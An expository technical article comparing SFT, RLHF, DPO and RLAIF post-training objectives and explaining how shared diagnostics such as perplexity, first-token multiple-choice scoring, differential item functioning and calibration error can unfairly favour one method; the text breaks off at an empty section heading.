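# Comparing SFT, RLHF, DPO and RLAIF models with a shared diagnostic

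## What SFT, RLHF, DPO and RLAIF each optimise

Pretraining adjusts a large language model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Much of the research on post-training concerns four methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Researchers often compare the resulting models with one shared diagnostic, meaning any measurement of a trained model, such as a benchmark score, a judge's verdict or a statistic of its probabilities. Readers need to know what each method optimises to interpret such a comparison, because the same score can closely match one training objective and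 differ greatly from another.

Two models appear in nearly all the formulas. The policy, π_θ, is the model being trained, with parameters θ, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that it produces answer y to prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen model, usually the one from which the training stage began, and is the baseline for measuring how far the policy has moved.

Developers usually apply these methods in sequence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe, which was standard when ChatGPT appeared: SFT on about 10,000 examples, then training a reward model on human comparisons, then reinforcement learning against that reward model. Tülu 3, a later and fully open recipe, uses SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, and a short final stage of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts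 with checkable answers. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models and then distil them into one. A model labelled "DPO" or "RLHF" in a paper has therefore nearly always been through SFT as well, and the label refers only to its most distinctive stage.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT takes prompts paired with example answers, written by people or by other models. The loss is the cross-entropy of pretraining, now averaged over these examples:

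L_SFT(θ) = −E[ Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

Here y_t is the t-th token of the answer and y_<t is the part of the answer before it. Developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them.

A perfectly trained SFT model reproduces the distribution of the example answers, faults included. If 70% of the examples for some kind of question open with an apology, so will 70% of the model's answers to it. The loss includes no examples of bad answers and no penalty for moving away from a reference model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning at similar performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better. The paper's explanation is that training on the model's own answers biases reinforcement learning towards solutions close to the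 starting model, whereas SFT can end arbitrarily far from it.

### RLHF and its optimum

RLHF starts from comparisons. A model, typically the SFT model, writes two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. Call the preferred answer y_w and the rejected one y_l. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that every answer has a hidden reward r*(x,y) and that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the gap in reward:

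P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( r*(x,y_w) − r*(x,y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero gives even odds, and a gap of 1.1 gives about 75%. The reward model r_φ, usually a copy of the SFT model with a single number as its output, learns by maximum likelihood on the comparisons:

L_R(φ) = −E[ log σ( r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l) ) ]

Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing.

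In the second stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy to maximise

E[ r_φ(x,y) ] − β · KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution lies from the reference model's, and β sets the price of that distance. The penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and guards against collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective has an exact optimum, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

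π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )

The ideal RLHF model is the reference model reweighted by reward. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while people prefer B to A three times out of four. At β = 1, the ideal model triples the odds of B from 1:4 to 3:4, so it gives B 43% of the time. At β = 0.5, the odds rise ninefold and it gives B 69% of the time. At β = 0.1, it almost always gives B. With a strong penalty, even a perfectly optimised RLHF model can still give the less preferred answer more often.

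### DPO

DPO uses the same kind of comparisons but dispenses with the separate reward model and with sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the optimum for the reward instead of the policy:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives a loss on the policy alone:

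L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the implicit reward, so the policy also serves as its own reward model. Each gradient step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks wrongly. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards, so both probabilities can fall during training as long as the rejected answer's falls faster.

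### AI feedback and verifiable rewards

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes RLAIF as replacing or supplementing human evaluations with those of an AI system, while keeping the same reinforcement learning methods. Constitutional AI, a well-known form, has a model criticise and revise its own outputs against written principles. The reward-model loss, the KL-penalised objective and the optimum are the same as in RLHF, except that r now represents the AI labeller's preferences. Developers can also use AI-labelled pairs with the DPO loss. If two models differ only in whether people or a model labelled their datasets, comparing them shows the effect of changing the labeller.

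Much recent evidence about post-training comes from another method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It replaces the learned reward with a check that returns 1 or 0, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches the base model restricted to its correct answers. If a base model gives three correct answers 10, 22 and 18% of the time and wrong answers otherwise, the optimal policy approaches 20, 44 and 36% for those three. Without the KL penalty, which some recent recipes drop, a policy that always repeats one correct answer scores just as well. Dymetman argues that training tends to concentrate on a few answers even with the penalty, because a real network cannot represent the optimal policy exactly, and a small β then favours a few safe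 answers over a distribution that preserves the base model's spread of correct answers but includes some errors.

### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution. The derivation assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons are plentiful and cover the possible answers, optimisation is exact, and the policy and reward model are flexible enough to express the right answer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) proves a version for finite datasets, showing that the two methods return the same policies if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and the policy class contains the unrestricted optima.

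Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that a further condition hides in the derivation. The RLHF optimum must itself give the preferred answer of every pair a higher probability than the rejected one, which requires

log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) > −( r*(x,y_w) − r*(x,y_l) ) / β

The example with answers A and B fails this test at β = 1, where the RLHF optimum still favours A. They argue that in such cases RLHF leaves the answers in the wrong order to stay near the reference model, while DPO keeps widening the gap in favour of B. They applied the test to Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1 and found that 45.5% of preference pairs failed it.

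The theorem is weaker than it looks, because its proof that the optima diverge treats the winner of each pair as fixed. With a fixed winner, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows for every pair, including those that meet the condition. Under the Bradley-Terry model the labels are random, with a quarter of people choosing A. If z is the implicit reward of B minus that of A, the average loss is −0.75 log σ(z) − 0.25 log σ(−z). This is lowest at z = log 3, or about 1.1, which is also the RLHF optimum for any β. A badly ordered reference model therefore does not by itself make the two methods' optima differ. The 45.5% figure matters because even a perfect optimiser of either objective would leave many pairs in the wrong order.

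Fixed winners are nonetheless common in practice, because most datasets record only a single rater's choice or the aggregated verdict. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note this in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* and warn against mistaking one recorded vote for a unanimous preference. DPO pushes the gap towards infinity when trained to the limit on such data, though an unrestricted reward model would do the same. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a variant, identity preference optimization, whose squared loss targets a finite gap. It also reports a small synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and the variant could avoid it.

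A stronger reason why DPO and RLHF can produce different policies is that real networks cannot express every distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO finds the closest match to the true reward among the implicit rewards the policy can express, and that which match is closest depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. In the paper's example, three answers have true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable number θ gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The policy starts uniform, at θ = 0. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. DPO fits them by raising θ, which necessarily lowers the probability of the second answer, the best of the three. With β = 2, θ comes out near 0.5, the probability of the best answer drops from 33% to 19%, and the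 expected reward falls from 2 to about 1.88. This happens even with clean labels and unlimited data, whereas exact RLHF would lower θ and increase the expected reward.

RLHF does not always have the advantage. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and compares the policies by their true reward minus the KL penalty.

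| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the ideal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the ideal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes strictly better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good |
| No | No | No fixed order; equal if both models have the same limits |

Shi and colleagues use InstructGPT, which has a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy, to illustrate how much the capacities of the two models can differ. Even when both models are adequate, limited data add another gap between RLHF and DPO. Shi and colleagues show a case where the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n samples, DPO's error in this case shrinks no faster than d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reach roughly (k log d)/n.

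Swamy et al. also tested how well the theory holds in practice by training small Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They compared ordinary and online DPO, using the same starting checkpoint, preference data, hyperparameters and DPO loss for both. Ordinary DPO trained on the original pairs. For online DPO, the SFT model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model built from the same preference data ranked them, and training used the top and bottom of each list. GPT-4o preferred the 1.4-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time after ordinary DPO and 56.1% after online DPO. At 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 54.9% and 60.8%. A second pass over the original pairs raised the smaller model only to 52.2%, so extra training does not account for the gap. Because both methods used the DPO loss, the experiment isolates the effect of training on the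 model's own outputs and does not compare PPO with DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* attributes the difference to summaries being easier to judge than to write. It argues that a reward model is therefore simpler to learn than a policy, and that using one narrows the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

### On-policy and off-policy diagnostics

Diagnostics, like training methods, can use either a model's own outputs or fixed texts. An on-policy diagnostic, such as the win rate in the summarisation experiment or the share of mathematics problems a model solves, scores answers the model generates. An off-policy diagnostic measures the probabilities the model gives to existing texts. One example is ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability.

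SFT and DPO train on fixed texts, so off-policy diagnostics measure something close to what they optimise. RLHF, RLAIF in its usual form and RLVR train on answers sampled from the model, so their objectives constrain the probability of a stored answer only indirectly, especially if the model would rarely produce it. Off-policy and on-policy diagnostics can also give conflicting results for a single model. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy (off-policy) and win rate (on-policy) rose together early in preference training, while the model was still close to its reference model, but became anti-correlated once it had moved far from it.

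## What makes a shared diagnostic fair

Researchers who compare post-trained models often rely on one score for three different questions:

- Which model serves its users better?
- Which model came closer to its own training objective?
- Which training method is better?

Finding out which of two models serves users better means comparing them as finished products. A company choosing an assistant can test both models on a sample of its customers' requests and keep the one that answers them better. One may win because of a larger starting model, cleaner data or its training method, but the cause doesn't affect the choice.

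Each model needs its own measure of how close it came to its objective. For an SFT model, the measure is the gap between its loss on unseen examples and the lowest possible loss. For an RLHF model, it is the gap between its reward, less the KL penalty, and the highest attainable value of that quantity. The two gaps are in different units. A model can also close its gap completely and still be of little use if the example answers were poor or the reward model was wrong.

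Comparing training methods is a causal question about how the model would have turned out if the developer had changed only the method. Answering it requires matched training runs and a stated goal and budget, because a method that does better than another with little data may do worse when there is plenty.

A diagnostic can be fair for choosing a model but unfair for choosing a training method. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimated language models' mastery of 100 skills, on a scale from 0 to 1, from their right and wrong answers on five benchmarks. It compared 81 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found significant differences on 14 skills. The tuned models did better on 11 of these, mostly instruction-following skills. This result is useful for choosing a model that obeys formatting instructions. But Arda and colleagues point out that the comparison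 does not isolate the causal effect of instruction tuning. It is even less informative about SFT, DPO or RLHF, because developers call models "instruction-tuned" whatever mixture of these methods they used.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The table shows each answer's probability under a reference model, its reward, and its probability under the RLHF optimum at β = 1. Each optimal probability is the reference probability times e^reward, divided by the sum of these products for all three answers, 2.793.

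| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × e^reward | RLHF optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.53 |

One diagnostic is expected reward, which is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.70 for the reference model and 0.29 × 1 + 0.53 × 2 = 1.35 for the RLHF model.

Another is cross-entropy on text drawn from the reference model, where lower is better:

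- Reference model: −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 1.03 nats
- RLHF model: −(0.5 log 0.18 + 0.3 log 0.29 + 0.2 log 0.53) = 1.36 nats

Both scores are correct, but they rank the two models in opposite orders. No model can have a lower cross-entropy on the reference model's text than the reference model itself, so any change to the probabilities raises the cross-entropy, whether or not it improves the model. The increase of 0.33 nats is the KL divergence of the tuned model from the reference, measured on the reference model's answers.

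Now suppose the reference is an SFT model that has learned its examples perfectly. Each model is then at the optimum of its own objective, so they score equally on how well they meet their objectives. The RLHF model has the higher expected reward, so it serves users better if the rewards reflect what they value. But neither score shows which method is better, because a developer could collect new examples in which A, B and C appear 18, 29 and 53% of the time, and perfect SFT on those examples would produce the same model as RLHF. The gain of 0.65 in expected reward would then be due to the information about good answers in the training data, which either method could have used.

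### Measurement invariance

Psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests, has a formal condition for comparing groups with one test. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the definition that Meredith published in 1993. Let X be the test score, ξ the trait it should measure, g a group of test-takers and F the cumulative distribution function. The test is measurement invariant with respect to the group if, for every level y of the trait,

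F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

A shared diagnostic is fair when, among test-takers with the same level of the trait, group membership gives no further information about the score. Pokropek and Pokropek (2021) describe this condition as conditional independence in *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications*. It does not require groups to have equal average scores. In *Part 2* of a workshop on the subject, Halpin lists two explanations for a gap between groups: a real difference in the trait, known as impact, and a difference in how the test's items work for each group. Both can hold at once.

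The three-answer example can serve as a test case, with expected reward as the trait and cross-entropy as the test. A model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.01, 0.63 and 0.36 has the same expected reward as the RLHF model, 1.35, but its cross-entropy is 2.65 nats rather than 1.36. The two models are equally useful, but a method that tended to produce models like the RLHF one would look better on this test than a method that tended to produce models like the other.

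Sühr and colleagues apply the condition to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on law would raise its average score, but few people would say that its general intelligence had increased. They conclude that nobody can claim invariance for such a benchmark between models fine-tuned to different degrees on different data. Nearly every comparison of post-training methods involves such models. Their argument is conceptual and does not rest on a statistical test of MMLU. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy on a dataset is still valid under this argument, as long as nobody reads it as a measurement of something broader.

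Personality questionnaires designed for people can fail when given to language models. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item questionnaire that about a million people had answered online. People who agree that they are extraverted tend to disagree that they are introverted, but the models often agreed with both. To measure this tendency, the researchers reversed the scores of the oppositely worded items and compared the averages of the two sets. The average difference was close to zero for people, 1.5 points on the five-point scale for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and 0.6 for GPT-4, which was not statistically significant. These models' scores therefore reflect a readiness to agree as well as any personality trait. If one post-training method made models more inclined to agree with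 statements than another, the questionnaire could make this look like a difference in personality.

### Differential item functioning

In practice, testers usually look for failures of invariance one item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test-takers of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. One standard check, which Pokropek and Pokropek describe, is a logistic regression for each item:

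log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + bS + cG + d(S × G)

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, S is the total score, which stands in for ability, and G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If d is zero and c is not, the item favours one group equally at every level of ability. If d is not zero, the advantage changes with ability. The tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias. The difference may come from a skill that the test ought to cover.

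In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard looked for DIF between translations of the same benchmark. They gave about 100 instruction-tuned models, all under 20 billion parameters, the 250 mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages and 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven. Models do worse overall in some languages, so a plain comparison of difficulty would flag almost every question. To correct for this, they chose as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, used them to align the difficulty scales, and tested the remaining questions against English.

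On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions showed significant DIF, ranging from 34% to 63% across languages. For Global MMLU, the average was 31.8% and the range 21% to 69%. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. Across both benchmarks, the typical shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points, and by about 38 points among the flagged questions. These rates exclude the anchor questions, which were the most stable. If none of the anchors shifted, about 36% of all MGSM questions did. The study compares language versions taken by the same models, so it shows how unstable benchmark questions can be but doesn't compare different kinds of models.

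*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 81 models' results on 398 items from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. The researchers sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal ability, then compared OpenAI models (21 in total) with Anthropic models (11 in total) within each band. Thirteen items showed DIF. HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers estimated ability separately for each type, only one item still showed DIF. The single score had apparently matched models that had equal totals but refused different types of request. Stewart and colleagues caution that the separate ability estimates are based on the same items being tested for DIF and can hide real differences between developers. Models from one developer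 also share training pipelines, so the 21 OpenAI models are far from 21 independent cases.

Two groups can differ widely in score without DIF. In the same study, models available only through their developers averaged 0.776 and models with downloadable weights averaged 0.507, yet no item showed DIF between them, meaning that models matched on ability performed similarly on each item regardless of group.

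No published study appears to have tested for differential item functioning (DIF) between models grouped by post-training method. Such a study would need many models per method, preferably from several starting checkpoints, and a measure of ability that does not favour any one method.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes two models that suggest what a shared diagnostic might find. Both are versions of Mistral 7B released with *SimPO* (2024), a paper that compared preference-training losses. According to *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models* (2025), the models in that release went through SFT on the UltraChat dataset and then preference training on the UltraFeedback dataset. One of the two used CPO, whose loss widens the gap in log-probability between preferred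 and rejected answers without a reference model and adds a term that raises the preferred answer's likelihood. The other used R-DPO, which adds a correction for answer length to DPO.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the CPO model answered 2,514 of 5,761 questions correctly and the R-DPO model 2,531. On one task, which asks for the humorous edit of a name, they scored 109 and 113 out of 250. But within that task, the CPO model led by about 30 percentage points when the correct answer was A, and the R-DPO model led by about 35 points when it was C. Luo and colleagues selected this pair as an illustration, and because there is only one model per loss, the contrast could come from chance in training. The example still shows that nearly equal totals are weak evidence that a benchmark works the same way for two models.

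### Three sources of unfairness

**Objective mismatch** arises when the score rewards what one method trained for. Cross-entropy in the three-answer example favours the model trained to imitate. Scoring an RLHF model with the reward model that trained it would favour the RLHF model. The mix of questions in a benchmark can also favour one model. In the comparison of 81 model pairs, average mastery after tuning was more than 0.01 higher on 38 skills and more than 0.01 lower on 36, so a benchmark's designer could favour the models before or after tuning by choosing the skills. Training towards a score is harmless for a buyer who wants exactly what the score measures. A model trained on checkable mathematics may well be the right choice for mathematics, although its accuracy there is poor evidence that its training method is better in general.

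**Readout mismatch** occurs when the way an evaluator extracts the score suits one method's outputs better than another's. An evaluator can read a model's multiple-choice answer from the probability of the letter, the probability of the option's full text, or a written response. Luo and colleagues kept the prompt fixed for 17 models and found that success depended more on which option was correct when they scored letters than when they scored text.

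Luo and colleagues also tried to correct the letter-based ranking by estimating each model's letter effects and removing them, but its rank correlation with text scoring fell from 0.98 to 0.88. An adjustment that sounds fair can therefore move a ranking away from the one an evaluator wants. Luo and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to state a target, such as performance under deployment conditions, before preferring one ranking over another.

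Whether tuning appears to help can even depend on the readout. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models beat their base versions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the prompt included worked examples. Without examples, the tuned Llama 3 70B did 32.7% worse than its base version and Kimi K2 31.2% worse. The base models used a decoding method that searches for reasoning paths, while the tuned models used repeated sampling, so the difference in decoding may account for part of the gap.

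**Pipeline confounds** are differences other than the method, such as the starting checkpoint, the data or the software. They do not affect a choice between finished models. A better diagnostic cannot remove them, because the score may reflect a real difference with another cause, but researchers can address them in how they train the models. Swamy et al.'s comparison of ordinary and online DPO, for instance, matched the data and the starting point, although online DPO used more computation.

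## Scores read from token probabilities

Evaluators use a language model's token probabilities to compute perplexity, score multiple-choice tests and measure the model's confidence. The formulas are the same for every model, but a probability learned by imitation means something different from one shaped by a reward.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a fixed text. By the chain rule, the probability of a text y with T tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Perplexity averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities and takes the exponential:

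PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t) )

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The product is 0.01, the average negative natural logarithm is 1.15, and the perplexity, where lower is better, is about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens.

The quantity inside the exponential is the SFT loss per token, measured on the test text. SFT on similar text therefore lowers perplexity directly, while reward training can raise it. In the three-answer example, perplexity rises from 2.8 for the reference model to about 3.9 for the RLHF optimum. Perplexity is better suited to comparing models that all learned to imitate the same kind of text. The models also need to share a tokeniser, because splitting the text into more tokens means dividing the total loss by a larger T.

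### Multiple-choice scoring

First-token scoring, a common way to mark a multiple-choice test, has three steps. The evaluator gives the model a question with options labelled A to D, reads the probability of each letter as the first token of the answer, and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice:

choice = argmax over o in {A, B, C, D} of log π(o | x)

The evaluator records the most probable of the four answer letters, however small its probability is. If a model gives "Sure" 90%, C 4% and A 3%, the evaluator records C, even if the model would go on to write "Sure! The answer is A."

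Reading scores from token probabilities suited models that had only been pretrained. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Look at the Text* that such models follow instructions poorly, so the text they write may contain no usable answer. Instruction-tuned models do write answers, so the researchers could compare those answers with the token probabilities on MMLU. They prompted the models for a single letter and used a trained classifier to identify the option each written answer chose.

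| Model | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer | Questions where the two disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b-Inst | 30.2% | 50.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 34.9% | 43.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7b-Inst-v0.2 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 10.2% |

Gemma ranked last when scored by its first token, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but second when scored by its written answer. Much of the difference came from how the models began their responses. Gemma usually repeated "Answer:" first, and the Llama 2 models began with a space. Scoring a later token made the results slightly more stable when the researchers altered the questions, but still less stable than scoring the written answers.

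An earlier paper from an overlapping team, Wang, Ma and colleagues' *My Answer is C* (2024), reports a written accuracy of 41.0% for Llama2-7b-Chat, with the same first-token figure. It also shows that the prompt can easily sway the first token. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", first-token scoring of Llama2-70b-Chat on opinion-survey questions gave C about 85% of the time, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

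A model's score can be lower when evaluators grade its written answers than when they use first-token probabilities. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every MMLU question in the "moral scenarios" subject, so it failed that subject in writing, although first-token scoring could still credit it with correct letters. Evaluators should count refusals when measuring what users will receive, but may prefer to exclude them when measuring what the model has learned.

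These results date from 2024 and compare finished models, not training methods. Work from 2026 still uses both readouts. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reads confidence on classification tasks from the probabilities of the label tokens. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) extracts the final answer from each written solution.

### Matching frequencies or choosing the best answer

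In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that evaluators often confuse distribution estimation with response prediction. A model estimating a distribution should give each outcome a probability equal to its frequency, while a model predicting a response should return the best answer and therefore put all its probability on it.

Their example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. A good estimator gives heads a probability of 0.6, which minimises cross-entropy. A model that has to guess the next toss does best by always answering heads, so its ideal probability for heads is 1, which would be an error for the estimator. Always answering heads is right 60% of the time, whereas sampling guesses at the coin's own frequencies is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

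Pretraining estimates the distribution of text, which can differ from the distribution of the events it describes. If people write about heads more often than coins land heads, a perfect text predictor will learn the frequency in the writing. Wagner and Abend cite research in which language models leaned towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of yellow bananas.

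Reward training shifts probability towards the best answer, by an amount that depends on β. If the coin-guessing model gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess and its reference model answers heads 60% of the time, the RLHF optimum gives heads a probability of 65% at β = 1 and 92% at β = 0.1. Neither number is the coin's true probability of heads, which is the same in both cases.

SFT does not guarantee that a model learns the true probability either. An SFT model would learn 0.6 from a record of tosses, but 1 from an expert's best guesses, which are all "heads". Wagner and Abend point out that instruction-tuning datasets contain responses selected for helpfulness, so their frequencies need not match those of the pretraining text, let alone real-world frequencies.

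They conclude that calling a tuned model's probabilities overconfident is often "a category error", because nobody trained those probabilities to equal the chance of being correct. This explains the cause convincingly but is a less convincing reason to ignore the problem, because a model can answer well and still have calibrated probabilities. If an evaluator takes the most probable answer from the estimator that gives heads 0.6, that answer is also right 60% of the time, and the 0.6 accurately measures its reliability.

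Wagner and Abend propose having the model state the probability in its answer. The accurate reply to "How likely is heads?" is 60%, so even training a model only to give the best answer does not favor an exaggerated probability. They acknowledge that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, but think further training can address this.

### Expected calibration error

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. The evaluator records a confidence for each of N answers, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

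ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, 40 of them correct, and 50 with 60% confidence, 30 of them correct. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05. The value depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. If the same model gave all 100 answers 70% confidence, its ECE would be zero because 70 are correct, but its confidence would not help identify the 30 wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 with constant confidence and 0.62 with the model's original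 confidences.

ECE also depends on accuracy. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE of one minus its accuracy, so raising its accuracy from 70% to 80% would cut the ECE from 0.3 to 0.2 without making its confidence more informative. Post-training usually changes accuracy, so this effect can distort comparisons between methods.

### Calibration after SFT, RL and DPO

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the pretrained Llama-2-70B with its chat version and found that the chat version's token probabilities were generally worse calibrated. OpenAI had reported a similar result for GPT-4. Tian and colleagues attribute the change to RLHF, although SFT may have contributed.

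Xie and colleagues came closer to comparing the methods. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, DPO and GRPO for 1,600 steps each. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all allowed labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether the answer it had written was correct, then divided the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over seven tests.

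| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT clearly did best. Xie and colleagues also conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but their averages only partly support this. Both methods lowered ECE, while GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged and DPO reduced it slightly. Because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, the experiment measures the effect of further training and does not show how reinforcement learning would affect a well-calibrated model.

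GRPO made the model more accurate but left it almost always certain, as Xie and colleagues note, so the fall in ECE is not evidence of better confidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the GRPO model was about 100% confident in nine of the ten bins. Its accuracy was 87.7%, so full confidence on every question would have given an ECE of 0.123, close to the measured 0.120. The starting model's ECE of 0.149 was also close to its error rate of 0.156.

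The coin example explains why SFT did so well. The training data included the question "Is this answer correct?" for a mixture of right and wrong answers. If 70% of answers of a given kind are correct, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward for these answers is highest when "Yes" has a probability of 1. SFT therefore trained the model to give the calibrated probabilities that ECE tests for, while GRPO did not, which makes the comparison a case of objective mismatch.

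The DPO result needs more caution because the drop in AUROC may come from the training pairs as much as from the DPO loss. Xie and colleagues describe the training data as identical, but DPO also needs rejected answers. They used randomly drawn wrong labels for classification and self-evaluation, and an empty string for mathematics and trivia questions. Training a model to prefer a correct solution to an empty string teaches it little about telling correct solutions from plausible wrong ones.

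Better calibration proved useful in a test on trivia questions, where the system looked up documents only when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. The same change increased the SFT model's rate from 2% to 84%. With lookups on 58% of questions, the system using the SFT model gained 95% of the accuracy that lookups on every question would have added.

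### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

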